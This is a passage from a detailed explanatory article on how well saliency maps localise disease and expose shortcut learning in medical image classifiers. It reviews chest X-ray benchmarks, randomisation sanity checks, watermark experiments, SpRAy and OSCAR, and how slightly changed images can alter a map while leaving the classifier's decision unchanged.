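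The share of the map inside the outline, which Kirscher used for the corner marker, needs no cut-off:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in G}S_i}{\sum_i S_i}=\frac{12}{20}=0.6$$

The outline covers a quarter of the image, so a uniform map would have a share of 0.25. Dividing 0.6 by 0.25 gives 2.4, so the outline contains 2.4 times as much of the map as it would if the map were uniform. This correction matters when outlines differ in size, because a larger outline contains a larger share of even a uniform map.

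Small changes affect the scores differently. Swapping the 5 with the 4 beside it would turn the miss into a hit, but would raise the share only to 0.65 and leave the IoU at 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 4 would lower the IoU to 0.4, while a cut-off of 1 would raise it to 0.67, so an IoU is hard to interpret without its cut-off. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) points out that the hit rate ignores the size and shape of the diseased area, while IoU penalises a map that spreads too widely.

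### The early chest X-ray benchmarks

Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on two public collections of chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; journal version 2021). One collection had 10,675 images with outlines of collapsed lungs, and the other had 14,863 images with boxes around pneumonia. They trained classifiers on each collection and kept about a tenth of the images for testing, including 246 with a collapsed lung and 601 with pneumonia.

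The researchers combined the results from all cut-offs rather than choosing one. At any cut-off, precision is the proportion of the highlighted area that lies inside the outline, and recall is the proportion of the outlined area that the map highlights. In the invented example, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises this trade-off in one number, and a perfect map scores 1.

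The team also scored two other ways of finding the disease. One used the same picture for every patient, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images. The other was a network trained directly on the outlines.

| What produced the map | AUPRC, collapsed lung | AUPRC, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring attribution method (a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
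| Average of earlier outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Highest-scoring attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but highlights whole regions instead of single pixels. Of the eight methods tested, which included Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, only XRAI did significantly better at finding either disease than the average outline, a picture made without using the patient's X-ray.

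The comparison with the outline-trained networks is less informative for an audit, because those networks show where the disease is but not how a separate classifier reached its decision. Arun and colleagues recommend them to anyone whose goal is to locate the disease.

The study had no human score for comparison. Saporta and colleagues supplied one in 2022, using chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital and seven attribution methods. The ten conditions tested included fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) explains that one group of radiologists drew the reference outlines and three others marked the same images separately. The second group's score shows how closely experts agree, and so how well a map could reasonably be expected to do.

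All seven methods consistently scored below the radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. The researchers concluded that clinicians could not yet rely on the maps to validate individual decisions. The images, outlines and scoring code are public, and researchers still use them.

### Newer results

A more recent test on the Stanford images found that the gap remains. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* compared Grad-CAM with radiologists on 520 findings, each a single sign of disease on one X-ray. The points radiologists chose fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM's highest-valued point did 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% of the time for a vision transformer.

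These averages combine diseases with very different hit rates. DenseNet-121's maps hit the marked area in 96.4% of cases of enlarged heart at the NIH, but in only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining at two hospitals in Hanoi. The heart is a large target in a predictable place, whereas a thickened lining is a thin strip that can appear in many places. A vendor who tests mostly on enlarged hearts could report an excellent hit rate even if the maps often miss the other diseases the product detects.

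*Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning* (Mellado, Mayeta-Revilla and colleagues, 2025) keeps mammograms at high resolution to try to improve localisation. The method moves a window across the mammogram, hides random parts of each window and records how the model's response changes. It produced two kinds of map, with average hit rates of 0.64 and 0.56. These figures are close to Grad-CAM's on the Stanford X-rays, but the images and lesions are too different for a fair comparison.

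Three-dimensional scans are a harder test because a map must highlight the right slice as well as the right place within it. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, trained a 3D convolutional network on each of three collections (breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI). They made Grad-CAM maps for 50 randomly chosen scans from each. A radiologist with five years' experience, who did not know which model had produced each map, judged whether it highlighted a slice containing the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

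Of the 150 Grad-CAM maps, 37 highlighted the right slice and none highlighted the core. Of those 37, 23 were of breast scans, 14 of chest scans and none of knee scans. Yet the breast and chest networks classified well, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92, while the knee network's AUC was only 0.69.

The same radiologist judged maps from a vision transformer the team had designed. These maps show attention, the weights with which the transformer combines information from different slices and patches. They highlighted the right slice in 136 of 150 cases and the core in 57, although only 3 of those 57 were knee scans. The transformer also classified more accurately than the convolutional network on all three collections. The team changed both the model and the mapping method, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It also relied on one radiologist's yes-or-no judgments, because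 outlining every lesion was beyond the study's scope.

### The same design, trained again

Training a network usually begins with random internal numbers, so two runs on the same images produce different models. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, Du, Jena and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects localisation. They trained small networks to sort the Stanford hospital's X-rays into six categories. They used three training procedures and ran each one five times, changing only the random starting numbers.

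Du and colleagues measured the IoU between the strongest areas of each network's maps and the radiologists' outlines. Both the IoU and the networks' accuracy varied substantially from run to run. They conclude that the runs based their decisions on different parts of the image, but the quality of the maps could also have varied. The networks averaged only 57% to 60% accuracy on 91 test images, so a well-trained commercial model may vary less.

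Arun and colleagues had found similar instability when they trained the same network design twice and compared the two sets of maps directly. They scored similarity from 0 (no common structure) to 1 (identical). On collapsed lungs, SmoothGrad scored 0.176 and XRAI 0.643, while the outlines from two outline-trained networks were nearly identical, at 0.976. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad again scored lowest, at 0.270, but XRAI reached 0.836, slightly above the outline-trained networks' 0.802.

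A localisation score therefore applies only to one trained model. If a company retrains its product, even with the same design and data, the old score is no longer good evidence about the maps hospitals will see. Researchers who want to describe a design in general need to train it several times and report the spread of scores.

### What a poor score can mean

A map may score poorly because the saliency method is weak, even if the model used the diseased region. For the vision transformer tested on the Stanford images, Grad-CAM agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP about how strongly the evidence was concentrated in the chest, while LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was a weak method for this model. Its low hit rate is therefore poor evidence that the transformer ignored the disease.

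Grad-CAM's coarse grid can also lower the score. For DenseNet-121, the grid had 10 cells on each side, each 32 pixels wide. If a nodule fills a square 16 pixels wide inside one cell, even a map that highlights exactly that cell has an IoU of only 0.25, because the cell has four times the nodule's area. Resolution can't be the only factor, though, because the transformer had a finer grid, with 20 cells on each side, but a lower hit rate.

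Shrinking an image to fit a model's input size can erase small signs of disease. The mammograms that Mellado and colleagues used averaged 2,647 by 3,387 pixels, while many standard networks accept images of only 224 by 224. At that size, a calcium deposit 10 pixels wide in the original would be less than one pixel wide, and if the model can't detect it, the saliency map can't correctly highlight it.

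The model may also have missed a visible disease. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 54.1% on all 827 outlined findings from Stanford, but 68.7% on only those the model had reported. An auditor should give both figures, because a map has little evidence to highlight when the model failed to detect the disease.

Finally, a map may miss the diseased region because the model itself relied on something else. Mellado and colleagues report that Pertuz and colleagues found little overlap between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines in mammograms, and suggested that the models relied on general features of the breast rather than on the lesions. If so, the maps were faithful and the poor overlap revealed a problem with the models. But blurred or unfaithful maps could also have overlapped this little. Kirscher's corner marker is a clearer case, because the occlusion map correctly highlighted only the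 marker and so would score zero against an outline of the pneumonia.

Evidence outside the outline is not always a shortcut. Arun and colleagues mention that a small lung volume, or signs that staff used a portable machine, may suggest that a patient is in hospital and so more likely to have pneumonia. Lung volume is a fact about the patient's body, while the type of machine is closer to a shortcut. A localisation score penalises reliance on either one equally.

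When a map misses the diseased area, an auditor can narrow down the cause by covering the diseased area and checking the classifier's score. If the score drops sharply, the map is probably wrong. If it hardly changes, the model may not have needed that area. Neither result is conclusive, for the same reasons that occlusion maps can mislead.

### Why a good score does not settle the matter

Some diseases are easy to locate without any explanation of the model. The average pneumonia box scored 0.465 in Arun and colleagues' test because pneumonia tends to appear in similar parts of the film. A vendor's map with the same score might look impressive on its own. Auditors should therefore ask how an average outline and the radiologists scored on the same images.

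A map can also match the diseased region without depending much on what the model learned. XRAI's maps matched the diseased regions best in both collections, but they changed too little when the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones.

Even a faithful map with excellent overlap can't rule out the chest-tube shortcut, because part of the tube may lie inside the outline of the collapsed lung. Arun and colleagues mention the tube as a possible cue that their scores would not properly capture, but did not test whether their own classifiers used it.

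False alarms provide firmer evidence that a model can respond to something in the chest other than the disease it reports. Hit rate and IoU cannot be used on false alarms, because a patient without the disease has no outline to compare with the map. The study of errors at new hospitals measured how concentrated each map was in the chest as a whole, corrected for area as in the invented example. DenseNet-121 reported 1,160 findings on the Hanoi X-rays, and 656 of them were wrong according to a consensus of five radiologists. Across the American and Vietnamese hospitals, its maps typically put about 1.6 times as much saliency on the chest as an even spread would, whether the finding was right or wrong.

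This measure is broader than a match with a lesion, so it can't show what the model mistook for disease. It does show that a map in a sensible location is weak evidence that a finding is correct. When the researchers kept only the half of DenseNet-121's reported findings with the most chest-centred maps, the proportion of false alarms in Hanoi fell from 56.6% to 50.3%. At the NIH, where the model had trained, the same selection raised the proportion slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%. Some of those NIH alarms may have been correct, because the labels came from written reports and contain errors. The researchers think that much of the difference between the hospitals came from the mix of diseases the model reported, which a buyer would not know before installing it.

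## Checking that the map reflects what the model learned

An edge detector is a filter that traces outlines wherever the brightness of a picture changes sharply. It uses no classifier and no training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. A map can therefore look convincing without depending on the model. The researchers proposed two tests for this problem, both of which destroy what a network has learned and then measure how much its maps change.

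### Replacing the weights

A network's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. The tester computes a map with the trained network, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same image. The tester then repeats this for each earlier layer in turn until the whole network is random. In a variant, the tester randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

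A map that depends on the learned weights should change a great deal when those weights are replaced. For example, if a classifier has two inputs and the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, its gradients are $w_1$ and $w_2$, so new weights give a new map. The researchers measured the change by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the map's values, and by structural similarity (SSIM), which Arun and colleagues also used to compare retrained networks.

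The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed clearly when parts of the network were randomized. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. It works like the plain gradient but discards negative values at many points on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

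Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies the gradients, even meaningless ones, by the image's difference from the baseline. But the signs of the map's values were scrambled, and when signs were kept, the rank correlation with the trained network's map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Anyone who looked at an unsigned version could easily mistake the random network's map for the trained network's.

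### Scrambling the labels

In the other test, the tester shuffles the labels among the training images and trains a new network on them with the same procedure. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it classified more than 95% of its training images correctly, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. If a method gave the same maps for a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses as for one trained with the original diagnoses, the maps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

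Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into more scattered patches. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. With Integrated Gradients, many attributions changed sign but the digit remained visible, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

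### The weight test on chest X-rays

Arun and colleagues applied the weight test to their networks for collapsed lungs and pneumonia. For each method, they calculated the average similarity between the maps in 50 random pairs. A method passed if the similarity between its original map and its map from a fully random network was below that average.

Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on X-rays of both diseases. The other five methods, including the plain gradient, failed on collapsed lungs, and two of those, including XRAI, also failed on pneumonia. The results for Guided Backpropagation on both diseases and the plain gradient on collapsed lungs reversed those from 2018, when Guided Backpropagation failed and the plain gradient passed.

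The team also checked how well the maps from random networks located the disease. SmoothGrad and the smoothed form of Integrated Gradients located collapsed lungs no better with the trained network than with a random one, and they located pneumonia better with the random one. Any overlap between these maps and the disease therefore can't be attributed to the network's training.

### Objections to the tests

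Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that a method that ignores the model is useless for debugging, but they doubt that the 2018 experiments identified such methods. A picture of a single handwritten digit has nothing to highlight except the digit, so even a good method might give similar maps for a trained and a random network. The same could happen with the many photographs in standard collections that have one centred object.

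Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which the correct map was known and should look different from a random network's. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, a photograph from one set of classes (an espresso, say) appeared beside one from another set (a baboon), and only the first counted towards the label. With both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object, while the untrained network's maps covered both photographs in a pair. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer either method, and that they may be too easy to pass. Their evidence consists mainly of example maps from simple tasks, but it is enough to show that a failure can come from the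 choice of images.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the tests measure change. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together), and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives about 0.5, and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so a method that produced only noise would pass easily. Plain gradients in common networks behave rather like noise, which helps explain their good results in 2018. The pass mark on the X-rays may have corrected for some of this, because a noisy method's maps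 of two patients also have little in common, which makes the mark stricter for that method.

Binder and colleagues also argue that some maps *should* stay similar in the early stages of randomisation, when the final layers are random but the early layers are still trained. If those early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after the final layers are randomised. They found this pattern when they randomised a photograph classifier from its twelfth layer upwards. The objection is weaker once every layer is random, which is the stage at which Arun and colleagues judged the maps.

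Finally, Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation tests with measurements of how the model's output changed when they replaced regions of the image with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better on this measure than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation tests. The group had some stake in the question, since LRP had scored poorly on those tests and Lapuschkin, who led the horse study, is a co-author. However, their argument about noise is mathematical, so its validity doesn't depend on that stake.

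Randomising the weights is still a quick way to screen a method, provided the auditor runs the test on the audited model with that model's own images and compares the maps both with and without the signs of their values. A pass shows only that the weights affect the map somehow, not that the map would reveal a shortcut.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues tested this directly in February 2026. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the first, a translucent watermark near the top of the picture appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. For each version, the team trained convolutional networks from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data.

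They first confirmed that the networks had learned the shortcut. The table gives the average AUC of each group of networks on each kind of test set.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with marks on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with marks on half of each | Tested without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

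The networks in the top row scored best when the watermark predicted the class, but their score fell to 0.79 when it did not. Networks trained on images where the watermark appeared equally often on both animals scored about the same in every test. A useful attribution method should therefore give the watermark far more importance in the top row's networks than in the others.

To check, the team computed maps for every test image, with and without the watermark, using five methods: Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (an approximation of SHAP that uses gradients) and Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. They ignored the signs of the importance values and divided the average for the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that pixels in that area were, on average, as important as pixels in the whole image.

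The ratio was usually about 1 for test images without a watermark and about 2 for those with one, whichever collection the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark on the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio ($R^2$), depending on the method. Only 2% or 3% was explained by whether the watermark had predicted the class or appeared equally on both animals during training. This effect was in the expected direction and statistically significant, but an auditor looking at a few maps would not notice it. The maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks that had never seen one in training.

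An edge detector and the raw brightness of the image gave similar ratios, though neither involves a model. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflected how conspicuous the watermark was.

Some maps that highlight the mark may still be faithful, because the network may be responding to it. A network that saw the mark equally often on cats and dogs may still process it, for instance to subtract it from the fur underneath. Networks that had never seen the mark did slightly worse when it appeared, so it evidently affected them. Auditors have difficulty telling a harmless response from a shortcut because the two look almost the same.

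Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the maps are faithful. Images normally store white as 1 and black as 0. The team swapped these values, which leaves the information in the picture intact, and repeated the study. The networks were about as accurate as before, but with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, a watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained on marked images. These methods roughly multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, so changing the value for white can alter the map even if the network's decisions stay much the same. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance.

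The researchers found a similar pattern with the lightness of whole photographs. They darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures in the training data. The networks' AUC was 0.97 on pictures altered in the same way and 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five methods, all except deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in bright pictures than in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned.

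The study used one type of network and each method's default settings. It did not include the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or occlusion. It also controlled only the watermark and the lightness, so some maps may have assigned even more importance to the animals.

### What remains of the horse case

Clark and colleagues chose watermarks because of the copyright tag in the horse pictures, and they ran LRP with the same settings that had highlighted the tag. Their results mean that the map might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it, so the highlighting alone was poor evidence of a shortcut. The finding that the classifier relied on the tag still holds, because it is based on the edited pictures.

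The original maps may also have contained more information than the cat and dog experiment suggests. LRP highlighted the tag for the Fisher vector classifier but not for the neural network. If the maps had only followed conspicuous objects, they should have been similar for both classifiers. But the classifiers have very different designs, and LRP passes the score back through them differently, so the difference between their maps could have come from LRP rather than from what they had learned.

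A saliency method that highlights conspicuous marks does limited harm in debugging. It will cause false alarms, which an auditor can dismiss by editing the image, and it may miss a faint shortcut. The harm is greater when a map is used as evidence that the model relies on the right features. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions on MRI and cancer cells on tissue slides often stand out from their surroundings. A map may highlight them for that reason alone, and a benchmark that inserts bright artificial lesions will make the methods it tests look better than they are. Kirscher's bright corner marker has the same weakness as a test case. A sensible control would be to show the marked X-ray to the network trained without markers and see how much of its map also falls on the corner.

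### Shortcuts the auditor does not expect

In these experiments the researchers knew what the shortcut was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the more realistic case in which the user of an explanation doesn't. They added artefacts to image collections, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and measured how reliably the explanations revealed the shortcut. Besides saliency maps, they tested explanations that measure a model's response to a concept the user supplies, and explanations that list the training images that most influenced a decision.

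None of the three was effective when the user did not already know about the artefact. They did worst with artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A blur has no outline for a map to highlight, and a reader who sees colour on the background has little reason to suspect blur. The saliency methods also sometimes indicated a shortcut in models that had none, which fits the later watermark results.

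*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduces a score for comparing explanation methods of all types on this task and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. Both lines of work rely on comparing explanations from models with a shortcut and models without one. An auditor of a commercial product usually has only one model and doesn't know whether it has a shortcut.

### A theorem about attribution values

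Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for certain methods, the value a pixel receives may give no information about how the model responds to small changes in that pixel. The main theorem has three conditions. The method must be complete, meaning that its values add up to the change in the model's score from the baseline. It must also be linear, so that if one model's score is the sum of two others' scores, its map is the sum of their maps. Finally, the possible models must include sufficiently complicated ones, with scores that can bend many times as the input changes. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear, and neural networks can be complicated enough. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

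Under these conditions, for any attribution value $\phi$ for pixel $j$ and any pattern $g$ of how the score changes near the pixel's current value, there is a model that has both. Its score equals $g(x'_j)$ for every image $x'$ in which the pixel stays within a set distance of its current value, and every complete and linear method gives the pixel the value $\phi$.

This can happen in a model with only one input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the input. Model B's score rises from 0 to 0.8 when the input reaches 0.7, then falls to 0.5 at 1. Integrated Gradients gives the input a value of 0.5 in both models, because each score ends 0.5 above its value at the baseline. Slightly reducing the input would lower model A's score but raise model B's.

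An auditor therefore can't tell from these values alone whether dimming a pixel would raise or lower the pneumonia score. The paper describes this as a test between two hypotheses, and shows that for suitably chosen pairs of models, a test based only on the attribution does no better than random guessing. The theorem shows that a map from such a method can't rule out that a classifier behaves like model B, though it doesn't show that typical medical classifiers do. The auditor therefore needs other information, such as the score after an actual change to the image.

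*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions, which give each feature a separate value, fail even on some extremely simple functions that involve a single group of correlated features. It contrasts this with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which needs complicated functions, and adds a positive result for methods that score whole groups of features together.

### Sorting the maps of a whole dataset

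A single map is ambiguous, but thousands of maps may contain a pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues' sorting procedure, which exposed the blue borders around aeroplanes, is called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It starts by computing a map for every image, often shrunk to a smaller size. It then scores the similarity of each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example by

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

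The score is 1 for identical maps and falls toward 0 as the maps differ more, at a rate that $\sigma$ controls. The software keeps only the links between close neighbours and gives each map a few coordinates so that linked maps are near each other. A clustering program or a person then divides the maps into groups. Someone still has to look at each group and decide whether it represents a shortcut.

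Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images for training and tuning, and a planted or existing cue matched the label in nearly all of those images. In the most skewed versions, only 10 of the 500 images in each class broke the pattern. They wanted SpRAy to separate these exceptions from the rest.

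SpRAy worked well on artificial pictures in which the cue was a bright or dark background, and every group label was at least 81% accurate. It did much worse on photographs of faces in which a bold watermark was correlated with smiling. It labelled 30 unsmiling faces as having the bold watermark, but only 6 did. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups.

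Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, even on the easy pictures. After trying many settings, Delzer and Bender had to draw the groups by hand on a two-dimensional plot. The choice of network layer mattered most, and attractive heatmaps did not reliably lead to good groups. Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have obtained the same results.

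About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so SpRAy had far more examples to work with than in these failures. Some of the "wrong" groups would also have interested an auditor. In slides of lymph-node tissue, SpRAy missed the colour difference between two hospitals but grouped together a few images that had a black bar across them. The bar appeared only among images of healthy tissue, so it was a possible shortcut the researchers had not planned.

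Once an auditor has found a few suspicious images, software can help to find the rest. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start with images that have unusual explanations or trigger unusual responses inside the network, and ask experts to check them. They use the confirmed examples to calculate a direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the artefact, such as a plaster beside a mole. They score every other image by how far it lies in that direction, have people inspect the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and recalculate. The method can then highlight the artefact in each image. They applied it to skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart traces. The method reduces the labelling work, but experts still have to recognise that an artefact is medically irrelevant.

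### Comparing the model with two others

If the auditor already suspects a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex, a more formal test is available. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, call theirs OSCAR. It compares the maps of three networks:

- the audited model, which predicts the disease;
- a reference model, trained to predict the disease from data in which it is about equally common in both sexes;
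- a model trained to predict the patient's sex.

The software divides each map into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and ranks them by average importance. For each model, it takes the median rank of every region over all the test images. It then fits a straight line to predict the audited model's ranks from the reference model's, and keeps the errors, which are the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. It does the same for the sex model. The main result is the correlation between the two sets of errors. A high correlation means that the audited model gives more importance than the reference model does to the regions that reveal a patient's sex. Another calculation shows which regions contribute most to the correlation.

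This design could also reduce the problem that Clark and colleagues found. A conspicuous object should rank high in all three models' maps, so removing what the reference model's map accounts for should remove much of the object's effect.

The researchers tested OSCAR on chest X-rays with a severe artificial bias. Of the 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with fluid around the lungs and 4,975 showed men without it, leaving only 50 that broke the pattern. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the regions, and fell towards zero as they added more exceptions to the training data. On face photographs, where the attribute was gender and the task was hair colour, the correlation started higher and eventually became negative.

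OSCAR also distinguished between a network containing information and using it. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex nearly as well from the internal values of the balanced X-ray network (AUC 0.909) as from those of the biased one (AUC 0.924). But the correlation was much lower for the balanced network, which also treated the sexes more equally.

The method assumes that the images line up, so that a region shows roughly the same part of the body in every patient. The reference model may also have shortcuts of its own. The researchers treat the correlation as evidence of reliance rather than proof. The auditor has to train two more networks, which requires suitable images with the attribute recorded for each. A developer can do this, but a hospital that has bought a finished product probably can't.

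### Groups of images with different shortcuts

OSCAR's median can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore make the three-way comparison separately for each image. This gives two maps per image, one of the regions that the audited model shares with the attribute model and one of those it shares with the reference model. The software sorts these pairs into a few recurring patterns, eight in the main experiments.

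The team tested the method on faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin lesions. On the X-rays, the maps linked to the patient's sex concentrated around the breast shadow and the lower areas outside the lungs, while the maps linked to the disease highlighted the lungs. Among the face photographs, the model misclassified nine of the ten images that best matched one pattern. Of the ten, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. Blond men were rare in the training data.

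Such groups can help an auditor decide which cases to inspect. The researchers measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors across the datasets and network types.

Masking gave less clear results. Covering the regions linked to the task lowered accuracy more than covering random regions in every case but one. Covering the regions linked to the shortcut often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but the gap between the best and worst patient groups sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened. The researchers do not consider these tests conclusive, partly because masked images are unlike the data the model was trained on. Like OSCAR, the method requires the auditor to name the suspected attribute in advance, so it can show where a suspected shortcut operates and whom it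 affects, but it will not reveal one that nobody has thought of.

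## How a changed image can move the map and leave the decision alone

Nearly identical scans often have different saliency maps, although anyone who relies on a map assumes they would have similar ones. A changed image is a copy with slight alterations that people rarely notice, chosen to change the map while keeping the classifier's decision the same. Someone could use one to make a model look more or less sensible than it is. Ordinary noise and file compression can also change a map, so honest users have a related problem.

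### A model with two pixels

Imagine a classifier for images of two pixels, with brightness values $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. Its score is the larger of the two values:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$$

The image (0.51, 0.50) has a score of 0.51. Slightly brightening the first pixel raises the score by the same amount, while slightly brightening the second doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), and the map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. Darkening the first pixel by 0.01 and brightening the second by 0.01 produces the image (0.50, 0.51). Its score is still 0.51, but its gradient is (0, 1), so all the importance has moved to the second pixel. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, each pixel changed by less than three brightness levels.

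Other attribution methods do no better here. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (0.51, 0) for the original image and (0, 0.51) for the changed one, because the same pixel is brighter at every step of the fade. Occlusion gives (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), since blacking out the brighter pixel lowers the score only from 0.51 to 0.50. These tiny values indicate that neither pixel matters much by itself, but software that scales the colours of each map separately would hide how small they are.

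Each gradient map correctly describes what would happen if one pixel of its image became slightly brighter. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) makes the same point about real networks. The maps before and after a change both measure the network's sensitivity accurately, and they differ because the network itself is fragile. The two-pixel model compares its pixels, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the map of (0.51, 0.50) that it ignores the second one. The map doesn't show how close the comparison was.

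### Surfaces of equal score

A two-pixel image can be drawn as a point on a square, with the first pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The points with a score of 0.51 form a line that goes straight up from (0.51, 0) to (0.51, 0.51), then turns a corner and runs left to (0, 0.51). The gradient is perpendicular to this line because a small step along the line leaves the score unchanged. The original and changed images lie on either side of the corner, so moving the very short distance between them turns the gradient by 90 degrees.

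*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) extended this idea to real networks. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 brightness values, and the images with a given score form a surface with one dimension fewer. An image can therefore change in many directions without changing its score. Where the surface curves sharply, a small step along it greatly changes the gradient's direction, and the map changes with it.

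Common networks have many sharp bends. They are built from units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The two-pixel model can be written with one such unit, as $x_2+\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$. The surfaces of equal score in these networks consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. To get a usable formula, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

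$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharp the bend is. A large $\beta$ gives almost the original kink, and a small one gives a gentle curve. For a network of these rounded units, they proved that

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\le\beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images with the same score.
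- $h(p)$ is the gradient map of $p$, rescaled to have length 1, so that only the relative importance of the pixels counts.
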